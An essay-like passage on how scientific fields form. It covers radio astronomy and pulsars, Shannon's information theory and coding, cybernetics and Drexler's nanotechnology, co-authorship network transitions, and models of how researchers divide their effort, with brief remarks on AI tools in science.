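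The two groups exchanged letters until relations broke down. In 1957 Mills and Slee published their criticism, calling the cosmological deductions from 2C "without foundation". That same year Peter Scheuer, who had worked with Ryle on the original argument, avoided the problem by analysing the overall distribution of the recorder's deflections instead of picking out individual sources. The slope he got from the 2C data agreed with Sydney's. The slopes below come from *Star formation across cosmic time with radio surveys* (2018). The last column shows what each implies for a telescope that can detect sources ten times fainter.

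| Count | Slope | Increase in number of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly filled, static space | −1.5 | 32 times |
| Cambridge 2C, 1955 | about −3 | about 1,000 times |
| Sydney, corrected, 1958 | −1.65 | 45 times |
| Ryle's later value, 1968 | −1.8 | 63 times |

Ryle was therefore right that the universe had changed, even though most of his sources did not exist. Checking only his conclusion against later knowledge would not have revealed the faults in his catalogue. Mills could expose them because he had an independent instrument with different weaknesses. Some of his own large sources, for example, later turned out to be blends.

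According to *Resolving the Radio Source Background*, the Cambridge group had fully understood the error by the time the criticism appeared. Frater and colleagues report that Ryle knew by late 1957 that the 2C slope was unreliable but refused to withdraw his claims. Both accounts could be true, since his group took great care over confusion in its next surveys. For an extensive account of the dispute, Frater and colleagues cite *Astronomy Transformed* (1976), by the sociologists Edge and Mulkay. The dispute lost most of its importance for cosmology in 1965, when two other Bell Labs researchers, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, found faint radiation left over from the Big Bang.

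### The signal nobody had planned for

Margaret Clarke, a Cambridge student looking for quasars in the early 1960s, noticed that some small sources flickered within a second or two when they were near the Sun. Kellermann, Cordes and colleagues (2009) say in *The exploration of the unknown* that her senior colleagues blamed her equipment. The cause was gas flowing out from the Sun, which made the sources twinkle, or scintillate, as air makes stars twinkle. Compact sources such as quasars twinkle most, so Hewish designed a telescope to pick them out by their twinkling. It had to record much faster changes than most radio telescopes could.

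Jocelyn Bell, later Bell Burnell, helped build the telescope and analysed its output by eye, 96 feet of paper chart a day. In *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?* (1979) she recalls that the group decided against using a computer at first, partly because a person can recognize different kinds of signal and programming a computer to do so was difficult. Six to eight weeks into the survey, in 1967, she noticed some "scruff" that looked like neither a twinkling source nor ordinary interference. She remembered seeing it before, from the same patch of sky.

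She began going to the observatory every day to record it at higher speed, and for weeks got nothing but receiver noise. At the end of November the signal came back as a series of pulses 1⅓ seconds apart. Hewish's first reaction was that they must be man-made, which Bell Burnell calls very sensible. The group then ruled out one explanation after another:

- The signal kept sidereal time, so it was unlikely to come from anything on Earth except other astronomers.
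- Colleagues detected it with a separate telescope and receiver, so it was not a fault in the equipment.
- Lower frequencies arrived later, as they do after passing through thin gas between the stars, and the delay put the source outside the solar system but inside the galaxy.
- The timing showed the Earth's motion round the Sun but no sign of a planet moving round another star, as the group would have expected if aliens were sending it.

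Just before Christmas, Bell found a second pulsing source in a different part of the sky, which made the alien explanation very unlikely. Astronomers soon concluded that these sources, called pulsars, were spinning neutron stars, the tiny and extremely dense remains of larger stars. Theorists had discussed neutron stars in the 1930s, but Bell and Hewish did not know of that work. Bell's thesis was about the sizes of radio sources, so she put the pulsars in an appendix.

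An automated system told to find as many quasars as possible would probably have discarded the scruff as interference, because it appeared at night, when twinkling should be weakest, and removing it would have made the quasar catalogue cleaner. A more capable system might have noticed the sidereal timing but would still have had no reason to spend weeks on recordings that showed nothing while the routine charts piled up. Bell wrote in her thesis that "the computer would not have been programmed to search for unexpected objects".

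The survey's goal was still useful, because without it nobody would have built a telescope that could record such fast changes. Norris (2016) similarly argues in *Discovering the Unexpected in Astronomical Survey Data* that ambitious goals lead to capable telescopes but are a poor guide to what those telescopes will discover. In one count of 17 major astronomical discoveries, ten were unexpected. Only one of the Hubble Space Telescope's ten greatest discoveries, as chosen by National Geographic, was among the key goals in its funding proposal, though Norris admits that the magazine's list is subjective.

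Software can now search for oddities. *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (Lochner, 2026) describes Astronomaly, a program that helped astronomers find a ring-shaped radio source unlike any they knew. But many of the oddest objects in a data set are faults in the images, and Lochner stresses that "anomalous is not the same as interesting". A scientist therefore scores a small sample for interest, and Astronomaly learns from those scores to rank the rest. A later version skips the search for anomalies and learns the scientist's interests directly. Such a program might well have flagged Bell's scruff, but it would have learned from someone like her what was worth following up.

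### Do instruments create fields?

The historian Derek de Solla Price and the physicist Freeman Dyson both argued that new instruments often open new directions in science. The physicist Steven Chu, whom Kellermann quotes, wrote that with new tools "you don't even have to be that smart to discover something new". Peter Galison, another historian, argued that instrument makers, experimenters and theorists work in partly separate traditions, so one can change without waiting for the others. Radio astronomy seems to support these views. Kellermann finds that theory generally played no part in the field's discoveries and sometimes delayed them.

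Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, tried to measure the effect across science. He classed 149 of 533 Nobel-winning discoveries, or 28%, as new methods or tools. The ten most widely used tools, such as the electron microscope and X-ray diffraction, each led to at least four later prizes. Most were cheap to develop at first, and their inventors were usually trying to overcome a limit of an existing tool. Krauss concludes that every major breakthrough is at its core a breakthrough in method. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, estimate that the share of papers mainly contributing new methods rose from about 20% in 1980 to about 40% in 2019.

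These counts show that tools matter a great deal, but not that a tool is enough to start a field. A sample of prize-winning discoveries leaves out instruments that produced no major discovery and results that nobody built on. Nearly all modern research uses sophisticated equipment, so its use in successful work does little to explain what set that work apart. The same caution applies to newer instruments, such as the sparse autoencoders that AI researchers use to look inside neural networks.

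Jansky's case is a better test because the instrument worked and the result was public by 1933. *The golden age of Australian radio astronomy* (Moran, 2018) notes that Reber developed the subject alone until the end of the war. The field grew once there were laboratories free to pursue it, people who could build receivers, and students to train. Reber could not compete with the new groups and sold his equipment to the US government.

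Someone also has to be able to interpret an instrument's readings. Several researchers before Penzias and Wilson had detected the radiation left over from the Big Bang, but had ignored it or attributed it to their equipment. Penzias and Wilson at first suspected their antenna too. They understood what they had found only after Penzias happened to hear of a group at Princeton preparing to look for this radiation. It took a theory to turn unexplained noise into evidence about the early universe, although Kellermann counts this as a discovery without theory.

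A discovery may not reach astronomers even when the instrument is good and the interpretation is correct. In 1967 Charles Schisler, an operator at a US missile-warning radar in Alaska, noticed pulses that returned every 23 hours and 56 minutes. Radar equipment is designed to detect pulses, and Schisler had learned to navigate by the stars while serving on bombers. He traced one signal to the Crab Nebula, later found about ten pulsars, and worked out at the Fairbanks library that he had made an important discovery. The military kept it secret for 40 years, so astronomers learned about pulsars from Bell.

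## Information theory, a field that began with a definition

Communication engineers in the 1940s had working equipment, but they could not say how much better it might perform over a noisy line. In a 1948 paper, Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, defined the amount of information a source produces and the capacity of a channel to carry it, and proved a theorem connecting the two. Information theory grew out of that paper. Shannon mainly needed a better way to state the problem, whereas Jansky had needed an antenna to make his discovery at the same company.

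### What engineers could measure before 1948

Nyquist (1924), in *Certain Factors Affecting Telegraph Speed*, asked how quickly a telegraph could send what he called "intelligence". A telegraph signal is a series of short pulses of current. If the sender can choose among *m* current strengths for each pulse, and sends a fixed number of pulses per second, then letters get through at a speed

*W* = *K* log *m*,

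where *K* is a constant. Going from two current strengths to four doubles the speed, but it takes sixteen to double it again. Nyquist could also compare existing codes with an ideal one. Morse code needed about 8.4 pulses per letter where an ideal code needed 6.1, partly because operators had to be able to read Morse by ear. He knew that interference limits how many current strengths a receiver can tell apart, but he treated this as a practical difficulty, and his formula leaves it out.

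Ralph Hartley, another Bell engineer, went further in *Transmission of Information* (1928). He called information "a very elastic term" and wanted a measure that did not depend on psychology. If a sender makes *n* selections from *s* symbols, there are *sⁿ* possible sequences. Hartley did not use this number directly, because it grows exponentially, while a telegraph finds one ten-word message no harder to send than the last. He wanted information to be proportional to the number of selections, and two systems to count as equal when they allow the same number of sequences. Only a logarithm meets both conditions, so he defined

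*H* = *n* log *s*.

A teleprinter character made of five two-way selections therefore contains five times as much information as a single selection.

Neither formula accounts for noise, or for some messages being more likely than others. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, recalls that engineers had important special cases but no general theory. In 1936 Edwin Armstrong realized that a radio signal could resist noise better if it used a wider band of frequencies. Homer Dudley's vocoder, described in 1939, analysed speech and sent only instructions for a machine to imitate it, which needed a narrower band than the speech itself. Pierce, Shannon's colleague, thinks Hartley's idea did little to explain such cases.

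Shannon told Pierce that he had been working towards his theory as early as 1940. Thornton Fry, who headed the mathematicians at Bell Laboratories, remembered telling Shannon that Nyquist and Hartley had ignored noise. Shannon did not remember the conversation, so it is unclear whether anyone suggested the problem to him.

### Information as a choice

Shannon began *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) by setting aside the meaning of messages, which he called "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The designer of a telephone line does not know what people will say on it, so the line has to work for every message they might choose. Hartley had already excluded psychology from his measure of information. Shannon went further by giving each possible message a probability and including noise in the theory.

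Suppose a source chooses among symbols with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. Shannon defined its entropy as

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

measured in bits per symbol. Entropy is the average uncertainty about the next symbol. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero.

One of Shannon's examples is a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. Hartley's formula gives two bits per letter, because there are four letters. The entropy is only 1.75 bits per letter, and a code achieves this by giving common letters shorter labels: 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. The average length is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 digits. Shannon proved that no code can average fewer digits per letter than the entropy, and that codes for long enough messages can get arbitrarily close to it.

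Shannon also estimated that about half of written English is redundant. One of his methods was to delete some of the letters in a passage and see whether a reader could restore them. In 1951 he had a person guess each successive letter of a text, and used the guesses to lower his estimate of the entropy of English to about one bit per character. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, the entropy would be nearly five bits per character.

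### The capacity of a noisy channel

Shannon then asked how much information gets through when noise changes some of the symbols. He subtracted the uncertainty that remains about the message once the signal has arrived. In his example, a line carries 1,000 random binary digits per second and one in a hundred arrives wrong. The remaining uncertainty is 81 bits per second, which leaves 919. Subtracting only the errors would give 990, which is too high because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. If noise made half the digits wrong, that method would give 500 bits per second, although the receiver would do just as well by flipping a coin.

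The capacity of a channel is the highest rate that this calculation gives for any source feeding it. If the channel flips each bit independently with probability *p*, the capacity in bits per use is

*C* = 1 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.11, the two terms of *H*(*p*) are about 0.35 and 0.15, so the entropy of the noise and the capacity are both about 0.5. By Shannon's theorem, a sender can communicate over this channel at any rate below 0.5 bits per use with as few errors as desired. Above that rate, some errors are unavoidable.

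The obvious way to reduce errors is to send each bit several times and have the receiver take the majority value. Repetition gives the following results on this channel.

| Times each bit is sent | Message bits per use of the channel | Share of message bits wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.1% |
| 11 | 0.09 | 0.05% |

Each reduction in errors slows the message down, and the transmission rate falls towards zero as the errors do. Shannon wrote that this is "by no means true" of every method, although he said one would expect it to be.

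He got round the problem by coding long blocks of bits together. In a block of *n* bits, the channel flips about 11%. There are roughly 2^(0.5*n*) ways to choose which ones, so any received block has about that many plausible originals, out of 2^*n* possible blocks. Suppose the sender and receiver agree to use only 2^(*Rn*) blocks, picked at random, where *R* is the rate. The average number of wrong blocks from their list that could be mistaken for the right one is then about

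2^(*Rn*) × 2^(0.5*n*) / 2^*n* = 2^((*R* − 0.5)*n*).

If *R* is below 0.5, this number shrinks towards zero as the blocks get longer. At a rate of 0.4, it halves with every ten bits added to the block. Longer blocks therefore improve reliability without lowering the rate, but they add delay because the receiver has to wait for the whole block before decoding it.

Shannon also found the capacity of a channel with bandwidth *W*, signal power *P* and steady random noise of power *N*:

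*C* = *W* log₂(1 + *P*/*N*).

Shannon's capacity formula put bandwidth, power and noise into one equation, which Nyquist and Hartley had not done. When the signal is 15 times as strong as the noise, each hertz of bandwidth can carry up to four bits per second. Doubling that rate by raising power alone requires a signal 255 times as strong as the noise. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, derived the formula independently, and William Tuller published his own justification in 1949. Pierce thinks the central idea of Shannon's theory was to deliberately code messages to fit a channel's capacity, so others could reach the formula without having the whole theory.

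### A target that took half a century to reach

Shannon's proof did not provide a practical code. He averaged the errors over all possible random codes, which showed that good codes exist, and even that nearly all of these codes are good, without finding one. A receiver using a random code with blocks of 1,000 bits and a rate of 0.4 would have to search a list of 2^400 entries. Shannon acknowledged that the method was generally impractical, and that nobody had described a series of codes approaching the ideal except in trivial or limiting cases.

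He did include a small code by his colleague Richard Hamming, which adds three check digits to every four message digits and can correct any single error among the seven. According to Pierce, Hamming was trying to deal with errors in relay computers; he had not got the idea from information theory.

Capacity gave people like Hamming a common measure of success, because they could now compare a code's rate with the highest rate possible. *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006), a history of the subject, says that finding practical codes close to capacity was the central objective for the next half century. Algebraic codes, which are built from equations like Hamming's, dominated the first couple of decades but turned out not to be the way to reach capacity. Codes inspired more directly by Shannon's random construction, particularly turbo codes and low-density parity-check codes, eventually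 came close. *Expansion Coding for Channel and Source Coding* (2015) reports that researchers have since proved that polar codes, another family, achieve capacity on a class of channels that includes the bit-flipping one, with a practical amount of computation.

Researchers could tell from the score how far their codes were from the limit, but not which kind of code would reach it. They still needed taste to choose an approach, and for about twenty years most of them worked on one that would not reach the limit.

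Before 1948 an engineer could have optimized other scores. To reduce the error rate, they would have repeated messages more or sent them more slowly, and to increase Hartley's measure, they would have used more distinct strengths of current. Neither score rewards a long code that keeps its rate while its errors disappear. Even a machine that was very good at optimizing would have had the same problem if given the same scores. Much of alignment research still lacks an agreed score.

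Capacity also leaves out things engineers care about, such as the cost of equipment and how long a caller will wait. For speech and pictures, which nobody needs to reproduce perfectly, someone must first decide what kinds of error are acceptable. Pierce says this takes an exhaustive study of what the recipient needs. He also points out that the vocoder and colour television exploit limits of human hearing and sight that their inventors had to notice for themselves.

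### How to judge a definition

Information could have been defined in ways other than entropy. In 1946 the physicist Dennis Gabor proposed a unit called the logon, which did not involve probabilities. He based it on the fact that nobody can determine a signal's timing and frequency exactly at the same time. Shannon later tried to define information more generally, as whatever all the encodings of a source have in common. Pierce judged that this idea had too little structure to lead to anything very valuable.

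Shannon could have defended entropy on the grounds that it is the only reasonable formula. He listed three properties that a measure of uncertainty should have:

- It should change smoothly as the probabilities change.
- It should increase with the number of equally likely options.
- It should give the same total when someone splits one choice into two successive ones.

Shannon then proved that only entropy has all three properties, up to a choice of unit. But he called this argument "in no way necessary" and wrote that the real justification of his definitions would "reside in their implications". The same formula gives the shortest average code length for a source, the extra information a receiver needs to correct its errors, and the limit on reliable communication. Shannon could not have known this from the formula alone, so he had to choose the definition and prove the theorems together.

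Expert readers disagreed about the paper even with its theorems in print. The mathematician J. L. Doob complained in a review that it was "not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable". Pierce thinks Doob missed both the paper's engineering importance and the new field of mathematics it had opened. Wiener reviewed the book version and soon turned to the human brain and Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that seems to break the laws of thermodynamics. Pierce heard from people he considered competent that Wiener had assumed he already knew what Shannon had done and never found out.

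Warren Weaver, whose Rockefeller Foundation programme had supported the phage group, understood the work better. He wrote the other part of the 1949 book and explained Shannon's results clearly. But he also argued that they mattered for the meaning of messages and their effect on behaviour, two subjects Shannon had set aside.

### The community and "The Bandwagon"

Pierce calls the theory "something of a delayed-action bomb". *Building a Bandwagon*, a chapter of a biography of Shannon, says that in 1948 only a small group of communications engineers could grasp its importance. In Pierce's view, most of the papers on information theory up to 1950, including much of the material at a London symposium that year, had nothing to do with Shannon's work. Mathematicians began to take the theory seriously around 1953, when Brockway McMillan and Aleksandr Khinchin published more rigorous versions of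 its basic theorems.

By 1955 the Institute of Radio Engineers had a Professional Group on Information Theory with its own newsletter. Shannon planned a seminar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for eight or ten advanced students, and forty people came on the first day. Many of the new enthusiasts for information theory came from other fields and took little more than its vocabulary, whereas the phage group had trained most of its recruits in a common set of methods.

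The press encouraged them. *TMI*, another chapter of the biography, describes a 1953 article in *Fortune* that compared the theory with relativity and quantum mechanics. Shannon had read a draft and asked for a more modest opening, saying his theory was "not in the same league", but the magazine kept the comparison. Researchers applied the theory to birdsong, among other things, and could often get funding quickly by mentioning it. One paper estimated that the human ear could take in 50,000 bits per second. Pierce objected that Shannon's theory is about designing an efficient code, but the ear's code is already fixed, and nobody knows the details of the source or the destination.

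In 1955 the chairman of the Professional Group, Louis de Rosa, asked members whether they should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon replied in 1956 with a 573-word editorial, "The Bandwagon". He wrote that information theory had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments", and warned that its prosperity could collapse overnight once people saw that a few exciting words did not solve all their problems. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in other fields and thought some results were already promising. But he said each application would need slow work on hypotheses and experiments, and was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain". He asked researchers within the field to publish a few first-rate papers instead of many half-finished ones.

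*TMI* says the editorial had the intended effect, but the main evidence it gives is that such a mild-mannered man felt strongly enough to write it. Three years later, Doob (1959), in *Editorial*, was still struck that "there are so few theoretical results".

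## Fields that stalled, and how scientists spread over problems

Molecular biology, radio astronomy and information theory all became established fields, so they are a biased sample. Historians write mostly about successes, which can lead readers to credit a success to whatever its founders happened to do, a mistake known as survivorship bias. Even if nine out of ten successful fields had a forceful organizer like Delbrück, we would need to know how many failed fields had one before concluding that organizers help. There are many failures to compare, and Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008) write in *The dynamics of scientific discovery* that "most new research directions are red herrings".

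Cybernetics and molecular nanotechnology both had able founders and wide publicity, but neither became the field its founders had planned. Databases of papers also help correct the bias, because they include millions of researchers whom no historian has written about.

### Cybernetics

Norbert Wiener described cybernetics as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea was feedback, in which a system uses the results of its actions to correct what it does next, as a thermostat does. Wiener had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, and he came to think that the same mathematics could describe a gun tracking a plane and a hand reaching for a pencil.

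From 1946 to 1953 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation paid for ten conferences on cybernetics. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired them, and the members included the mathematician John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. Shannon came as a guest and in 1951 showed the group a machine that could learn its way through a maze. Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics* sold far better than its publishers had expected.

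Cybernetics had two of the four things that Mullins thought a group needed, money and an organizer. It was weaker on the other two, a research programme and a place to train students. Its members had no common experiment. A psychiatrist and an engineer could each recognize feedback in their own subject, but neither could easily check or build on the other's results. After each meeting, the members went back to departments that trained students in other subjects. In the early 1950s Wiener broke off relations with McCulloch, and the conferences soon ended.

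Many ideas from cybernetics succeeded in other fields. Engineers developed the mathematics of feedback into modern control theory, and Bateson took the idea into family therapy. The simplified neuron that McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943 is an ancestor of today's neural networks. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in the mid-1950s, later said he had chosen the term partly to avoid association with cybernetics. The original name lasted longer in the Soviet Union, which set up institutes of cybernetics. A funder who backed cybernetics in 1946 would therefore have supported ideas that proved valuable, but mostly in fields with other names.

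### Molecular nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed building objects by placing molecules one at a time with tiny machines called assemblers. He published a short technical paper in 1981, the popular book *Engines of Creation* in 1986, and the detailed technical book *Nanosystems* in 1992.

His best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In 2001 Smalley argued that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

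Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. He pointed out that living cells already build precise molecules with enzymes and ribosomes, and said his machines would hold reactive molecules in position and press them together. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they did not work in water. In their last published exchange of letters, in 2003, Smalley also accused Drexler of frightening children with stories of self-replicating robots.

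Drexler and Smalley disagreed about whether positioning molecules mechanically is enough to control a wide range of reactions. Smalley had a strong argument against one kind of assembler, but it didn't rule out every kind. Drexler's calculations suggested that physics allowed his machines, but he had no way to build one. In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such systems would work, and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

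By then most of the money had gone elsewhere. Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) reports that the US National Nanotechnology Initiative largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is that kind of work.

Muehlhauser compared Drexler's field with cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He noticed that advocates of both had sought popular attention before doing much technical work, and had been dismissive of the scientists closest to them, who were chemists in Drexler's case and cryobiologists in the other. Those scientists were the most natural recruits for the new fields, but they then worked to keep the advocates out. According to a history by a cryonics supporter, cryobiologists changed their society's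 bylaws to block new members with links to cryonics.

Muehlhauser is very unsure that any of this mattered. He notes that doubts about whether the technology could work at all may fully explain the slow growth. We cannot separate these explanations with only two cases, because researchers with few laboratory results have more reason to appeal to the public, and scientists in neighbouring fields have more reason to object.

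Bioethics, which he studied more closely, met much less resistance from neighbouring professions. American doctors had largely neglected medical ethics as an academic subject. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in it. Philosophers and theologians took up the subject, with perhaps $10–20 million from foundations and other early funders, and 84% of medical schools required such a course by 1984. In Europe, where doctors had kept control of the subject, bioethicists had much less influence. The same kind of work could thus succeed or struggle depending on whether an established profession wanted to control the subject.

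### Could anyone have told at the time?

Someone choosing between new fields by reputation in the late 1940s would probably have picked cybernetics, which had famous members, a foundation's backing and a best-selling book, while the first phage meeting drew eight people. Workshops and courses wouldn't have shown which field to choose either. Muehlhauser found that these often help a young field grow, but they can do so even if its central claims are false.

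A better sign was whether a newcomer could use one of the field's results to do the next piece of work. A student who finished the phage course could run an experiment and count plaques the next day. An engineer who had read Shannon could compare a code with the capacity of the channel. But a reader of *Engines of Creation* could not build a small assembler and improve on it, and someone leaving a Macy conference had only a new way of describing their old problems.

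This test would sometimes have been wrong too. Reber's results were solid and other people could have extended them, yet hardly anyone did for years. McCulloch and Pitts's neuron took decades to show its full practical value. The test is also a product of hindsight, since it comes from the same few cases it seems to explain. At most, contemporaries could have judged which fields were ready for many more researchers, but not which ideas would eventually matter.

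### When a network joins up

Luís Bettencourt and David Kaiser looked for a sign of field formation that does not depend on a historian's judgment. They used the papers in each of several fields to draw a network of authors, linking any two who had published together. A young field consists of many small, separate groups. Later, most of them join into one large component, so that a chain of co-authors connects nearly everyone.

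The networks also become denser as they grow. If *N* is the number of authors and *E* the number of links between them, then

*E* = *A* *N*^*α*,

where *A* and *α* are constants for each field. When *α* is above 1, the average author gains co-authors as the field expands. For nanotechnology *α* is 1.36, so each time the number of authors doubles, the number of links grows by a factor of 2^1.36, or about 2.6, and the average author has 28% more links.

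*Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) reports the transition in all nine fields studied, though at very different sizes. The table shows six of these fields, along with cold fusion from the 2008 report.

| Field | Authors in the data | Authors when the network joined up |
|---|---|---|
| Scrapie and prions | 14,620 | 61 |
| Cosmological inflation | 3,410 | 114 |
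| Quantum computing | 7,518 | 171 |
| String theory | 25,022 | 915 |
| Nanotechnology | 333,990 | 1,460 |
| Sustainability science | 36,984 | 6,285 |
| Cold fusion | 1,637 | never |

Cold fusion began in earnest in 1989, when two chemists in Utah announced they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Other laboratories could not reliably repeat the result. Small size does not explain why the field failed to join up, because it had more authors than all but one of the other fields in the table had at their transitions.

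Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, suggest that "pathological" fields never make this transition, but they studied only one such field. The lack of a transition may also be a symptom of a field's failure rather than its cause, since people have little reason to collaborate on an effect they can't reproduce. String theory made the transition without any experimental confirmation, so the transition shows that researchers share enough concepts and methods to work together, but not whether they are right. The nanotechnology row mostly covers the chemistry and materials science that took over the name, so it isn't evidence about what happened to Drexler's programme.

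Near the transition, when a field comes together, the study's data fit a picture of close-knit groups arranged in a line, with a few people linking each group to the next. Bettencourt and Kaiser call this evidence suggestive because the measurements are noisy. In earlier work, they found that ideas spread through a field like a very slow disease that is hard to catch, because newcomers need long training before they publish. One would expect this from Polanyi's account of apprenticeship.

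### Safe problems and famous scientists

By the time a network has become connected, many researchers have already chosen the field. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, studied the overall pattern of such choices in about 6.5 million abstracts from biomedicine and chemistry. They built a network of chemicals, linking two whenever the same article dealt with both, and sorted the links that appeared between 1983 and 2008 by whether anyone had published them before.

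Repeats of known links made up 85.8% of the total, new links between known chemicals 12.4%, and links involving a chemical new to the literature only 1.8%. These shares hardly changed, even as the number of unexplored links for every known one rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Scientists do not seem to have responded to the growing choice, though most of the unexplored links were surely worthless.

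Citations may help explain why scientists choose safe projects. Papers that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for papers with a new link and 12.90 for papers with a new chemical. But a riskier project is also more likely to leave a scientist with nothing to publish. To match the expected citations of a safe project, a project on a new chemical needs at least 8.38/12.90, or 65%, of the safe project's chance of success, and a project on a new link needs 76%. Foster and colleagues think risky projects are unlikely to do that well, so safe projects bring more citations on average.

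They could not check this directly, because failed projects leave no abstracts. Survivorship bias also affects their finding that winners of 137 scientific prizes took more risks than other scientists, since the database does not show how many people took the same risks and won nothing. Still, the results fit the idea that scientists mostly play safe and occasionally gamble on a major discovery. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* reports Evans's suggestions for changing this, which include rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs did, or funding people independently of their projects. The Rockefeller Foundation had funded Delbrück in much this way.

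The presence of established scientists in a field can affect which problems people choose to work on. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had recently worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. An algorithm defined each subfield by the content of its papers, so the study could include people who had never worked with the eminent scientist.

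After a star scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, this increase had offset the collaborators' decline. Non-collaborators' papers among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited ones barely changed. Most of the newcomers came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on different literature.

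Few of the stars had held positions with direct control over grants or journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders stayed away mostly because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Fewer newcomers entered, even after the star's death, where the star's collaborators were especially close-knit or controlled access to funding and journals.

These were small areas of a mature science with settled standards, so the result may not hold in a new field. Even so, an outsider trained in biochemistry might have persuaded the phage group to take Avery's evidence about DNA seriously sooner.

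### Dividing researchers between methods

A group can distribute its members badly across the options even if every member judges those options correctly. In his 1990 article *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a community should divide its researchers between rival methods, and whether individuals making their own choices would arrive at that division.

Suppose ten researchers are working on a problem and there are two methods, exactly one of which is right. Everyone agrees, correctly, that method A has a 0.7 probability of being right and method B 0.3. If *n* people work on the right method, they succeed with probability 1 − 0.5^*n*, so one person has a 50% chance and two have a 75% chance. Nobody succeeds with the wrong method.

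Each researcher who simply wants to work on the more promising method will choose A. With *n* people on A and the rest on B, the group's chance of success is

*P* = 0.7(1 − 0.5^*n*) + 0.3(1 − 0.5^(10−*n*)).

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that the group succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.97 |

Putting six people on A and four on B is very slightly better than five on each. The tenth person on A adds less than 0.001 to the group's chance, because the other nine would almost certainly succeed if A is right. The same person would add 0.15 by being the first to work on B. Good individual judgment can therefore spread a group badly over problems, and giving everyone better taste would not fix this if they all still chose the likelier method. The same danger exists for AI agents that run on one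 model and share its preferences.

Kitcher argued that less noble motives can help. Suppose researchers care only about winning a prize, which goes to a random member of the successful team. When all ten work on A, each has about a 7% chance of winning. Someone who moves to B alone has a 15% chance (0.3 × 0.5), and so has a reason to move. People keep moving until seven are on A and three on B, which gives the group a 96% chance of success. Competition for credit, which Foster and colleagues found to favour safe problems, can also draw people away from crowded ones.

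How far a group should spread out depends on how quickly extra workers stop being useful. If the problem were much harder, so that each person on the right method had only a 5% chance of solving it, ten people on A would succeed with probability 0.28. Moving one of them to B would lower this to 0.27. The phage group may have been in a similar position when it settled on seven viruses, because there was far more to learn about them than a few laboratories could cover.

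In a new field, nobody knows these probabilities, and the right method may be one that nobody has thought of yet. Kitcher's model explains how to divide people between known methods, but not how to find new ones.

### AI tools and the range of topics

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, accepted by *Nature*) reports a similar conflict between individual and collective interests. The researchers used a language model to identify the papers that used AI among 41.3 million published in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Only 0.75% did. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

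To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how much of that space a batch of papers covered. The AI papers covered 4.63% less than the others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working around the same popular results without building on each other's work. The work that cited each AI paper was slightly more varied than usual, so the narrowing did not come from individual AI papers leading to less varied research.

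Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data. *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, by Djajadikerta, gives a historical example that helps explain why that could matter. In the nineteenth century, William Farr found that deaths from cholera in London were higher in low-lying districts. He blamed bad air that collected there, but the cause was contaminated water. An AI system trained on his records might have predicted the next outbreak very well, but it could not have discovered a waterborne microbe, because nobody had recorded anything about one.

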